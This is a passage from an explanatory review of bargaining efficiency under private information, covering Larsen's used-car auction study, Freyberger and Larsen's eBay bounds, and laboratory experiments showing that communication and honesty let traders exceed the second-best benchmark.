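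The two benchmarks are close because most buyers who reach the bargaining stage value the car more than the seller does, often by thousands of dollars. The second-best rule still blocks worthwhile trades in 3–13% of negotiations, but the buyer values the car only slightly more than the seller does in these cases, so little is lost.

About 35% of actual negotiations fail. In the published version, Larsen estimates that 49–64% of failed negotiations over dealers' cars had gains from trade, and that the total loss for these cars is 17–23% of first-best gains. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large owners, the figures are 58–69% and 12–20%. In the published abstract, Larsen combines both groups and reports that over half of failed negotiations had gains from trade and that 12–23% of the available gains were lost. In the working paper's abstract, Larsen gives the same range for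 lost gains but reports that 17–24% of negotiating pairs fail to trade despite gains from trade. This is the same result expressed as a share of all negotiations instead of only the failed ones.

A simple take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller could in principle recover most of the loss, since it does almost as well as the second best. But the buyer's expected gain would fall from $822–845 to $474–649, while the seller's would rise from $1,171–3,088 to $1,870–4,349. This matters because the auction house needs to attract both sides. Sellers would also need to know the distribution of buyers' values to choose the right price.

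The second-best benchmark assumes even more knowledge, so a new procedure could recover at most the gap of $377–1,123, and a practical one may recover less. Larsen suggests that the gap may also exist because the traders are playing an inefficient equilibrium, or because alternating offers are inefficient in every equilibrium. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The auction before the bargaining prevents larger losses by selecting the highest bidder to negotiate with the seller. When Larsen simulated negotiations with a random bidder instead, they lost 39–45% of first-best gains.

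### What the estimates depend on

Larsen assumes that values are private and independent once the common features of the car are taken into account. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, dealers could learn something about the car's resale value from another dealer's bid. Larsen argues that dealers' values depend mainly on local demand and on their own stock, but acknowledges that some common element is likely.

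The estimate of actual gains also relies on the assumption that all the negotiations in a sample follow the same equilibrium. The value distributions can be estimated without this assumption, so the finding that the two benchmarks are close together depends less on it than the finding that actual bargaining falls short does.

The traders' values also reflect their alternatives. A buyer who expects to find a similar car next week will pay less for this one. Larsen holds these alternatives fixed, so the results measure how much today's pairs would gain if only today's negotiation became efficient. If every auction house adopted a better procedure, traders could expect more from future negotiations, and walking away today would become more attractive.

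Few other markets have comparable estimates. Larsen cites a study by Ambrus and colleagues that found a 14% loss in ransom negotiations for captives held by North African pirates. Only one side's value was private in those negotiations.

### Bargaining on eBay without a model of equilibrium

*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) studies less experienced traders in a market where no auction reveals the buyers' values. On eBay, a seller can post a list price and invite offers. At the time of the study, each side could make up to three offers, and the buyer could always pay the list price. The data cover 12,012 negotiations in 2012 and 2013 over 36 products, mostly used phones, games consoles and other electronics.

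Freyberger and Larsen do not assume that the traders play an equilibrium. Their weakest assumption is that nobody offers or accepts a price worse than their own value, and nobody walks away from a better one. This implies that every pair that traded had something to gain. Anywhere from none to all of the pairs that failed to trade could also have had something to gain, so the first-best probability of trade could lie anywhere between the observed rate of trade and 100%.

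To narrow this range, they compare negotiations with the same list price. They assume that when a buyer's first offer is higher, the buyer's value for the item and the gains from trade are at least as large. Suppose two sellers each list an item at $300. One buyer opens at $200 and reaches a deal, while the other opens at $290 and does not. Under these assumptions, the second pair must also have had gains from trade.

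For the most popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations led to a sale, but the assumptions imply that at least 50.8% should have. At least 46% of worthwhile trades therefore failed. Across the 36 products, this minimum failure rate ranges from 18% to 54%, with a median of 37%. The true rate could be higher, although the published abstract presents the 37% as the failure rate itself.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a higher first offer only makes gains from trade more likely, the minimum for the phone falls from 50.8% to 27.0%, which is no evidence of inefficiency. If sellers with higher list prices must also have higher values, it rises to 88.9%, but Freyberger and Larsen reject this assumption because it produces contradictory bounds on sellers' values for every product. Their preferred assumptions produce no contradictions, although this does not prove that they are true.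 The median also changed between versions of the study, from 43% in an earlier working paper to 35% in the 2023 draft, which covered 44 products.

The study does not estimate the second best, so it cannot separate the loss that private information makes unavoidable from any further loss in the bargaining itself. In the uniform example, the second-best rule blocks 44% of worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the gains. A 37% failure rate could therefore occur even if eBay's traders were doing as well as private information allows.

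### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values, so first-best gains are known exactly, and pays subjects according to their gains. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, by Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter, reports eight experiments on split-the-difference bidding. On the whole, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bidding resembled the linear equilibrium. That equilibrium secures 84% of first-best gains when values are uniformly distributed, so subjects can capture a large part of the gains without contradicting the impossibility theorem.

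Subjects may also misstate their values when they have no reason to. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had 40 students bargain for 50 rounds with random, anonymous partners. Sellers' values were uniform between 0 and 100 and buyers' between 0 and 200. Subjects traded at the midpoint of the bid and the ask, and the experimenter paid each trader a bonus of half the gap between the two. For example, if a buyer with value 120 bids 120 and the seller asks 60, the price is 90. The buyer gains 30 from the trade and 30 from the bonus, for a total of 60, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's ask.

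These are the VCG payments, with the experimenter covering the deficit, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The instructions explained that a subject's own offer affected only whether a deal took place. Buyers still bid below their values, and sellers asked above theirs. In an earlier experiment by Parco and Rapoport, with the same values but less explicit instructions, the bonus produced more agreements, though far fewer than predicted. A designer therefore cannot assume that traders will report honestly just because honesty is a dominant strategy.

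Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that subjects who could talk before making offers did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. The pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both values. In the uniform example, a seller with value 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.5 do not trade in the linear equilibrium, because their values are less than 1/4 apart. If they talk and both offer 0.45, they trade.

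In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and no communication in a similar game with independent private values. Communication again helped subjects do better than economic theory predicts. McGinn and colleagues attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, as when one person reveals their value and the other reveals theirs in return.

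### How people can beat the second best

These results are consistent with the theorem. A conversation followed by sealed offers is itself a bargaining procedure, so by the revelation principle its equilibria cannot do better than the second best. If pairs do better, at least one of the theorem's assumptions about behaviour must fail.

The simplest possibility is that people are honest even when lying would pay. If both traders in the uniform example report their true values and split the difference, they reach the first best. But a seller who expects an honest buyer does best to ask 2s/3 + 1/3, which raises the seller's expected gain from (1 − s)²/4 to (1 − s)²/3. The table shows what happens if the seller takes advantage of the buyer's honesty:

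| Split-the-difference bidding, uniform example | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Buyer honest, seller takes advantage | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Both strategic (linear equilibrium) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

One honest trader is enough to beat the second best, but honesty reduces that trader's gains when the other side exploits it. When both are honest, each would gain an average of only 0.028 by lying. If values ran from 0 to 100 points, this would be less than 3 points per round, so even a mild dislike of lying could keep people honest. The same dislike might matter less to a dealer who could gain hundreds of dollars on every car.

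Larsen mentions other explanations from work by Bazerman and colleagues. People may care about the other person's gain as well as their own, or be unable to misstate their own value convincingly. If a seller can tell in a face-to-face conversation that a buyer is understating their value, the buyer no longer needs an information rent to be honest.

The used-car traders had less opportunity to build this kind of trust. They usually negotiated through calls from the auction house. It discouraged them from meeting because they might have completed the sale elsewhere to avoid its fees. Larsen's method did not rule out gains above the second best, but the traders' gains fell short of it. The study does not test whether direct conversation would have helped.

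Evidence from eBay's German site suggests that communication can help outside the laboratory. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when the site began letting bargainers send messages with their offers. Negotiations in their sample typically succeeded 44% of the time. Bargainers who used messages were eight percentage points more likely to trade than they would have been without them, which reduced the failure rate by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people needed time to learn to use messages well.
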